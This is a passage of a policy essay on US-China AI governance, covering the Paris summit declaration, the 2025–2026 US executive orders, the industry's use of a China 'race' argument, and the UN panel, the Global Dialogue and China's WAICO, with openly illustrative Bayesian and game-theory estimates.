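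France also knew that it might lose the American signature. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests. Diplomats had been discussing drafts since at least 14 January, before Trump took office, and the European Commission had a final version by 4 February. France could have replaced the vocabulary that the new administration disliked, but kept it.

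Whether different wording would have won American support depends on why Washington refused to sign. Worldcrunch's commentary blames the administration's worldview, noting that Trump had already left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. If so, no wording would have been enough. If the leaks fully explain the refusal, a shorter text without "inclusive" and "sustainable" might have succeeded. Neither explanation is directly about whether Washington would accept limits on AI development.

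### Why Britain refused

The British government's public reasons for not signing partly conflicted with the American one. A spokesman said that it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". The government also thought the text did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions AI poses for national security. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald observed that this seemed to be the opposite of the American reason.

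Other British decisions that week are consistent with this explanation. Britain signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day, so the word "sustainable" can hardly have been the problem. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said Britain would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would involve American companies. Asked whether the government had followed Washington, the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American reasons for refusing to sign. Downing Street insisted that "This isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

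Many people doubted the British government's explanation that it had not signed because the declaration was too vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The Times wrote that Britain appeared to have sided with Washington, and Tasioulas and colleagues saw both alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than Europe's. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. One person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint.

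Britain's official reasons may therefore be incomplete, but they show that a government could refuse to sign the declaration and still want firmer safety rules. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, went further and urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague and unambitious, CSIS reported. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said afterwards that this weakness had led countries not to sign. A government that took the institute's advice would have been recorded as a non-signatory alongside the United States.

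Tegmark's explanation does not fit the American case, however. Nothing Vance said in Paris suggests that his government wanted a stronger declaration, and according to the leaks, it tried to remove language. Washington's refusal was probably not a demand for more safety, but it is unclear how far Washington objected to restraint itself rather than to the declaration's wording.

### A text that said little about the gravest risks

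In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. As Transformer noted, the Paris draft did not mention thresholds. The final text did not mention them either. Bradley thought the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, complained that it ignored the security risks of superintelligence.

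Nearly 100 experts had just published the first *International AI Safety Report*, which covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI systems, but the copy of the declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada does not mention it. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the report was discussed in a back room, while companies and researchers presented their safety plans in hotels around the city.

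Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", though its statement would please China hawks as much as advocates of an international agreement. It asked governments to take the risks of misuse and loss of control more seriously. It also wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI and pay more attention to the supply of chips, neither of which the declaration addressed.

Tasioulas and colleagues, however, welcomed the shift from existential threats to sustainability, human rights and the future of work. On that view, the declaration dealt with the right problems, and the American refusal to sign it did more harm than the safety campaigners would accept. But the signatories promised little on those problems either. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that on fundamental rights they had "just committed to talking more".

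American participation would have changed very little in practice. It would not have obliged OpenAI or Google to test a model, delay a release or open a data centre to inspectors. The observatories and the public-interest platform could go ahead without the United States. Governments had already committed elsewhere to the UN dialogue and scientific panel.

The refusal may have done more damage indirectly, by making agreement among the leading AI powers look hopeless. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, although the reason was the lack of tangible results rather than American behaviour alone. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that international cooperation realistically needs American support, and that a narrower agreement on the security of the most advanced models would have a better chance of getting it. Such an agreement, which nobody offered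 Washington in Paris, would not require the broad regulation that Vance attacked.

### What China's signature reveals

The declaration was easy for China to sign. It gave the United Nations a prominent place, promised help for developing countries and favoured open AI models, all of which suited Beijing's existing positions. It also called for AI that was transparent and "human rights based". China censors its own chatbots, but it could accept those words because nobody was going to check whether it followed them. By signing, China could appear more cooperative than the United States without giving anything up.

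The earlier example of a vague declaration put the probability of signing at 0.95 for a government ready for restraint and 0.9 for one that was not. Suppose someone thought before the summit that there was a 0.3 chance that Beijing was ready. The updated estimate is the chance that Beijing is ready and signs, divided by the total chance that it signs:

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

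The signature has raised the estimate by about one percentage point. Suppose someone had also asked Beijing to let foreign inspectors check how much computing power its laboratories were using. A government ready for restraint might accept with probability 0.6, and one that was not ready with probability 0.1. The table gives the results and a variant discussed below. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

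| What Beijing does | Probability if ready for restraint | Probability if not | Estimate, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the Paris declaration | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Signs, if signing was harder than it looked | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Accepts the costly test | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Refuses the costly test | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 1.06 for the Paris signature and 6 for accepting inspectors. China would have to sign about 33 declarations like the Paris one to provide as much evidence as accepting inspectors once. Even that overstates the value of the signatures, because it treats them as independent, and a government that signs one undemanding text for appearances will probably sign the next for the same reason.

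An advocate could object that 0.9 is too high a probability that a Chinese government opposed to restraint would sign, since Hallam reported that China's decision to sign surprised some observers. The second row of the table uses a lower probability, and the estimate still reaches only 0.34. To make the signature strong evidence, an advocate would need to show that such a government had good reason not to sign, and the contents of the declaration do not suggest one.

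### What the American refusal reveals

If the estimate for Washington also starts at 0.3, with the same probabilities of signing, Washington's refusal lowers it to about 0.18, a much bigger change than China's signature produced.

Those probabilities assume that Washington found the wording acceptable, but this administration did not. Suppose that an administration ready for restraint on AI, but hostile to talk of inclusion, sustainability and the UN, would have signed with a probability of only 0.3, and one that also opposed restraint with a probability of 0.2. The refusal then lowers the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.27. The leaks point towards this figure, because they describe objections to words that have little to do with controlling advanced AI.

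Vance's speech is better evidence of the American position than the missing signature, because he argued openly against holding development back. If an administration ready for restraint had a 0.2 probability of sending its vice president to say this, and one opposed to restraint had a 0.6 probability, the estimated probability that the administration is ready for restraint falls again, from 0.27 to about 0.11. The 0.2 allows for the possibility that Vance was mainly bargaining with Europe over its technology rules.

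These estimates apply to a particular administration in its first weeks. The United States had signed similar declarations at the two earlier summits, and Keegan McBride, then a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that the speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from Biden's approach. A position that reversed so quickly might reverse again, but this instability also makes a promise from Washington worth less to Beijing.

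Washington was plainly an obstacle to the declaration itself, and Beijing was not. It is less clear which government is the larger obstacle to an agreement with real limits. Someone who began by giving each government a 0.3 probability of accepting such an agreement would, after Paris, put Beijing at 0.31 and Washington at 0.11, and so would see Washington as the main obstacle. Almost all of that gap comes from what Vance said, and almost none from China's signature. A hawk who began with Beijing at 0.05 would move only to about 0.053, and would still have good reason to consider Beijing the larger obstacle.

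## US AI dominance policy and the argument from Chinese competition

Vance's speech in Paris followed a policy that Trump had set in his first week back in office. The policy puts American leadership in AI ahead of new rules, and its defenders justify it mainly by pointing to China. They argue that if Washington slows American companies down, Beijing will not slow Chinese ones, and China will take the lead. Anyone who calls Washington the main obstacle to agreement has to answer that argument, because if it is right, American refusals are a sensible response to what China would do anyway.

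### The orders of January 2025 and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, Trump revoked the executive order on safe AI that Biden had signed in October 2023. The order was one of 78 items revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, migration, climate policy and the general burden of regulation, and none was specific to AI.

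Biden's executive order did not limit what AI laboratories could build. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, it had provisions for developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, and it told agencies to study the risks. The White House text of the order also called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems and asked agencies to consider the views of allied countries, among others. By revoking the order, Trump gave up a source of information that matters for diplomacy, because officials who know little about what their own companies are building are poorly placed to negotiate about it.

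Three days later Trump signed the replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American leadership, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The administration published the plan in July 2025. The table compares the wording of these texts with that of a June 2026 order on testing frontier models.

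| Text | On leadership | On international bodies | On China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 23 January 2025 | "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | No mention | No mention |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | "a race to achieve global dominance" | Objects to "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'" | "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | "our global AI dominance" | No mention | No mention by name, only "adversaries" who steal American technology |

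The Action Plan is the only one of the three that includes a foreign policy. Its official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, has seven headings on diplomacy and security. They include exporting American AI to allies, tightening export controls and investing in biosecurity, but none is about negotiating with China. The administration also wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

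The plan tells American diplomats to use their position in international bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*. The article suggests that the administration objected more to burdensome regulation than to Chinese influence. According to the Atlantic Council, the bodies the plan lists include the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. China belongs to neither, so some of the complaint about these bodies was about America's allies, which supports the article's reading.

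The administration addressed safety in the plan. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict. It proposed research on understanding and controlling models, and regular meetings between agencies and researchers on how to test them. Such work could one day support shared safety practice with China. But its proposal for testing Chinese models was to check them for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and it asked intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign frontier projects.

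The administration's domestic AI policy hardened in late 2025 and later softened. In July 2025 the administration accepted that states could pass "prudent laws" on AI. By December Trump had issued an order against differing state rules, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he called Biden's approach an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

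Concern about what new models could do to computer security brought a partial change in 2026. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May with AI executives present, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model. The version Trump signed privately on 2 June reduced this to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

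The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* places nearly all its firm duties on federal agencies. They must strengthen their own computer defences and form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. They must also develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

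The order's framework is voluntary for developers, and agencies have until 1 August to design it (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). A company can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model ahead of its public release, and it can help choose those partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order gives officials no power to stop a release. Its test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not identify a model whose danger was that it could help make a biological weapon or might escape human control.

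Lawyers and the White House describe the order differently. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says it is voluntary in form but has mandatory implications, and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, consider it the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance and report that the White House denied on social media that it was overseeing models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The White House is right that the text allows companies to decline, but a company that wants government contracts might find it awkward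 to be the only one that does.

The order helps the case for an agreement with China by giving the United States an official process for deciding that a model is dangerous in at least one respect. This begins to fill the gap in official expertise that the Asia Society pointed out. But the benchmark is classified, so American officials could hardly share it with Beijing. The order also shows that the administration will accept some testing when the danger is to its own computers, although Trump first rejected the text for fear of losing ground to competitors. His language had not softened by September 2026, when the New York Times reported on his views about AI regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

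### Why American rules became a question about China

The policy rests on the argument that rules slow American laboratories, that Chinese laboratories will not face equivalent rules, and that the country that leads will gain an advantage the other may never overcome. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, applied this argument to Biden's order in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. He said the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

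Democrats use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper finds that the prevailing view in both parties is that regulation must not hamper the country's ability to outcompete China. In 2024 a congressional commission on China went further, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts.

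The argument from Chinese competition is strongest against rules that bind only Americans. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would leave the American lead roughly where it was. A defender of the policy who also rejects such an agreement has to argue that Beijing would refuse or cheat, or that a growing lead matters more than the safety the agreement would provide. Politicians who invoke China against a domestic bill rarely say which of these they believe, and many may never have considered the question.

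Biden's record shows that a government can believe it is in an AI race with China and still seek agreements. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 Axios report that his senior officials were privately preoccupied with keeping China from winning in AI. The same administration sought both the Geneva talks and the nuclear pledge. For most of 2025, the Trump administration showed interest only in staying ahead.

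Rendall and colleagues dispute the assumption that racing is the safe choice. They argue that the United States might lose. A race could also make war more likely, by encouraging governments to automate nuclear decisions and by making each side unsure how strong the other is or afraid that it will soon fall behind. The winner might also hurry and build AI that nobody can control, and its lead would then matter little. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries. Much of the disagreement about the policy comes from different estimates of how likely loss of control is.

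### How technology companies have used the argument

The study *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. Liu presented much of the study in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on newspaper advertisements, company submissions to government, congressional testimony, campaign spending and comments from China specialists. Liu traces the argument from 2017, when China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and notes what each speaker was asking for at the time.

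Technology companies and investors that invoked competition with China usually wanted money or fewer rules. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. When the plan was published, Meta's head of global affairs welcomed it, citing "fierce competition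 with China", according to TRT World's *What's Trump's AI action plan*.

Companies have also used the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by selling its technology around the world. Liu finds that Biden's officials were closer to Anthropic's view and Trump's to Nvidia's.

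It is harder to show that any of this changed policy. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their stance when he brings up China. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China because it works. But Andreessen is describing the success of his own lobbying, and Hashim is inferring the argument's effect from what lobbyists do. American officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and some would surely have wanted to outpace it without any company's encouragement. Liu accepts that some of the argument's promoters sincerely believe it, and the argument could be true even if companies profit from it.

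Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that, under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, funded research groups that Liu credits with shaping Biden's export controls. Liu discloses this and criticises policies that the foundation's grantees helped bring about, so the funding doesn't seem to have made the account more favourable to them.

If companies are behind much of the American position, American voters and legislators could in principle change it without any change in China, which would strengthen the advocates' case for starting with Washington. Changing it would still be difficult. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

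### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued, in a 2025 article in The Wire China with the independent researcher Kristy Loke, that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubted AGI was close, that the country's leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a giant state project to build it. Official plans concentrated on spreading AI through the economy. On this account, the only real race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of a Chinese AGI to justify racing.

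Liu's article updates the evidence to the spring of 2026. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. The government has made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need. Leading Chinese scientists disagree about whether scaling up language models can produce AGI, and several think AGI will need a physical body.

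The evidence on the other side is mostly about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Their models are only months behind American ones despite much lower spending, so they are presumably trying hard. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion for 2026 alone.

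Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute paper that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called this shortage the main constraint on their ambitions. Chan attributes the constraint to limited capital as well as export controls. The fact that a Chinese laboratory spends a fraction of what OpenAI spends therefore doesn't show whether it would spend more if it could. Sihao Huang said in an older interview with 80,000 Hours that the Chinese government was very much motivated by the idea of "winning" the technology race.

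What China does with the resources it already has is better evidence of its aims. Beijing could direct its scarce chips to one or two laboratories, but it has not. It also turned down Nvidia's H200, as Chan pointed out, although a government preparing for a long contest might refuse foreign chips to build up its own suppliers. These choices suggest that in early 2026 Beijing was probably not trying to reach AGI first. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do if its advisers became convinced that AGI was near. Rendall and colleagues were still cautious in October 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

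By the same test, the American government isn't obviously racing to AGI either. Private companies pay for most of the work, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". China's emphasis on adoption doesn't reassure an official who thinks this way, because adoption is what the two countries are competing over.

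Most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence does not weaken the case against unilateral American rules either, because Chinese companies would keep improving their models whether or not Beijing wanted AGI. His evidence is more useful for judging whether Beijing would sign an agreement. A government that does not prize AGI would give up less by accepting limits on it, so it should be somewhat more willing to sign than hawks assume. But Beijing does want to catch up, so it would still give something up by accepting limits that kept Chinese laboratories several months behind, even if it never cared about AGI.

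### A refusal based on an expected refusal

Advocates argue that the American position is self-reinforcing. They say Washington refuses restraint because it expects Beijing to refuse, and Beijing has less reason to hold back when it sees Washington racing. A Cambridge University essay collection warned in June 2026 that calling AI competition an arms race can bring one about (Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but fears that a strategy of maximum acceleration could produce something far worse than the threat it is meant to counter.

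Samm Sacks of the think tank New America gave Liu an example. She was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's remark, and it doesn't show that those people would otherwise have prevailed, but it is direct testimony that American language weakened the people in China whom American advocates most want to strengthen.

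Whether such a circle exists depends on what each government wants. The table uses invented numbers to show how Washington might rank four outcomes, with higher numbers better. Beijing is assumed to rank its own outcomes the same way.

| Outcome for Washington | Racing alone is dangerous | Racing alone is a prize | A prize, but both sides detect cheating quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
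| Only Washington races | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Beijing races | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Washington should hold back if the chance that Beijing will is above | 67% | Never | 25% |

If *p* is the chance that Beijing holds back, the first column gives Washington an average of 4*p* for holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. The advocates' circle is real in this case, because two governments that trust each other will both hold back, while two that do not will both race, even though each would prefer that both held back.

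The second column has no circle because Washington does better by racing whatever Beijing does, so Chinese reassurance would not help. This is the position of someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything. The third column starts from the same belief but adds good verification. A government that cheats then gains only a short head start before the other resumes, and the other loses little time. Washington can then hold back at little risk even if it thinks Beijing will probably cheat. Such verification would do more to change the American calculation than friendlier speeches from either capital.

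Hawks reply that the expectation of a Chinese refusal may be correct. McGuire thinks it is, and China's slow response in 2024, when Washington was the one asking, gives that view some support. But a correct forecast could still be self-fulfilling. In the first column, two governments that both expect a race will both race. The important question is whether Beijing would behave differently if Washington made a serious offer. The Geneva talks do not settle it, because neither side is known to have proposed limits there.

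Some American officials also have a reason to refuse an agreement regardless of how they expect Beijing to behave. In the spring of 2026, after Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". An official with that view might reject a jointly written standard even if China were certain to keep it, and to that extent the obstacle is in Washington. But Bessent objected to who sets the standard, and the Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, which he would lead.

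### Ferguson's case for agreement first

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, accepts much of what defenders of the policy say about competition but concludes that an agreement with China is needed. According to *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column published in The Irish Times, he describes two arms races, one among a few American companies and the other between the United States and China. Washington has chosen not to regulate the first largely because of the second. Ferguson therefore considers such an agreement necessary to control the "mafia-like" competition among the companies.

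Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke start from the same two races, but they think the real one is between the companies and that China is mainly an excuse for it. If they are right, Congress could regulate American laboratories now and lose little. On Ferguson's view, any rule strict enough to slow the laboratories will fail in Washington until Beijing has agreed to something similar.

Recent events support Ferguson on strict rules but not on mild ones. Biden asked developers for safety information and Trump set up voluntary testing, both without any Chinese commitment in return. But Trump rejected the earlier text of the June order over American competitiveness, even though the scheme it described was also voluntary. A mandatory limit on training would burden companies far more than a 90-day review, so the objection about China would be much stronger.

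Ferguson's view also makes the two governments' positions harder to separate. If strict domestic rules have to wait for a deal, American campaigners would do better to ask Washington to offer Beijing terms that take effect only when both sides accept. The offer would not require the United States to slow down alone, so the usual argument from Chinese competition would not apply. It would also be a demanding test of Beijing's willingness to agree.

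## UN bodies and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Ferguson wants a deal between Washington and Beijing. Most other governments would also like a say, but the two countries disagree openly about the forums that would give those governments one. The Trump administration has told the United Nations to keep out of AI governance, while China has backed the UN's work and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. None of these bodies can restrict what an AI laboratory builds, so China has given up very little by supporting them.

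### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 a UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel on AI, similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular meeting on AI policy. Governments promised both later that month, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created both in a single resolution, giving neither the power to make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review existing research once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and researchers, and does not cover military AI.

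The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. The same day, it demanded a recorded vote on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Since American diplomats were willing to vote alone, the administration probably did not yet think the AI bodies were worth opposing.

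The US position hardened within weeks. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI (Axios, 2025). He also described social equity, climate "catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

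Kratsios did not reject every kind of agreement. He said a flourishing future depended partly on "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and he called for "dealmaking and diplomacy". The deals he described were sales of American AI to friendly countries, but the speech did not rule out an agreement directly with Beijing. The UN launched the Dialogue the next day. Microsoft and Meta took part, but the US government did not.

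In February 2026 Washington forced a vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

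The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel's first report, in July 2026, contained no regulations or policy recommendations. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, thought recommendations would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. American officials had complained after Geneva that their Chinese counterparts treated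 such dangers as theoretical. Yet Washington had voted against the panel that was now describing one of these dangers, and Beijing had voted for the panel's members.

By then the United States had softened its boycott. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty at the first full session of the Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Ten months earlier, the administration had refused even this modest form of participation. Delegations from 163 countries attended the session, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

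### China's action plan and the launch of WAICO

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the United States released its AI Action Plan. As CSIS describes it, the Chinese plan makes the United Nations the main place for governing AI and ties rule-making to "bridging the digital divide" between rich and poor countries. The same month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and stressed that each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

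Shortly before Kratsios spoke, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, told the Security Council that AI must stay under human control and that major powers should be prudent about its military uses. He offered developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. He also urged governments to reject "high fences around a small yard" and remove "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS takes as a clear reference to American export controls. On that reading, Ma was asking Washington to remove those controls, but he didn't offer any similarly specific limit on Chinese laboratories.

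He also wanted rules "based on broad consensus". CSIS thinks this approach would dilute American influence. If consensus means every government has to agree, China could also block any rule it disliked.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as UN secretary-general António Guterres watched. Xi announced the new organisation the next day, Wu (2026) reported in *World AI Conference* for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Reuters headlined its report "Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order". Participants in a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said the Chinese government had presented itself as a partner that would help other countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap", in contrast to an exclusive club.

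The 29 founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the membership to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the eight as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. African countries made up a respectable share of the founders, though some participants in the closed discussion complained that WAICO had few African members. They were right that no Western country had joined.

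### What WAICO asks of its members

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It will promote international cooperation and guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology among the organisation's objectives. Both accounts describe aims, but neither mentions any duty to test a model before release, report an accident, cap the size of a training run or admit an inspector.

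WAICO's members presumably accepted some ordinary obligations, such as rules for voting or paying for the headquarters. But if China had agreed to limit its own laboratories, its diplomats would surely have publicised the concession. WAICO had not settled its leadership or governance when it launched, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, so its members might still give it real work on safety. The promise that each country can develop AI according to its own circumstances would make that harder.

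WAICO's membership is another problem, because without the United States it could restrain at most one of the two leading countries, China, which founded and hosts it. The UN panel's report put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent.

WAICO is poor evidence that Beijing would accept restraint. China put money and diplomatic effort into it, but a government determined to race could do the same to gain influence. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees WAICO as part of a contest between the United States and China in which soft power matters as well as funds, and thinks that becoming the world's "norms-setter" for AI would be "no small feat". Participants in the closed discussion thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. Some suggested that China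 had helped other countries build their capabilities more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

A smaller Chinese initiative could be more useful for safety. At another meeting in Geneva that July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Participation is voluntary, and evaluation can mean measuring how well a model performs rather than how dangerous it is. But shared safety practice would need common testing methods.

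### How good are the American objections?

Kratsios's main fear is central control. He told the Security Council that broad over-regulation increases the danger that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy. The fear of central control is reasonable for a strong agreement, such as one creating an international inspectorate that could shut down any large data centre, because somebody would have to decide who ran it. It is hard to see the same danger in a panel of 40 scientists that writes an annual report.

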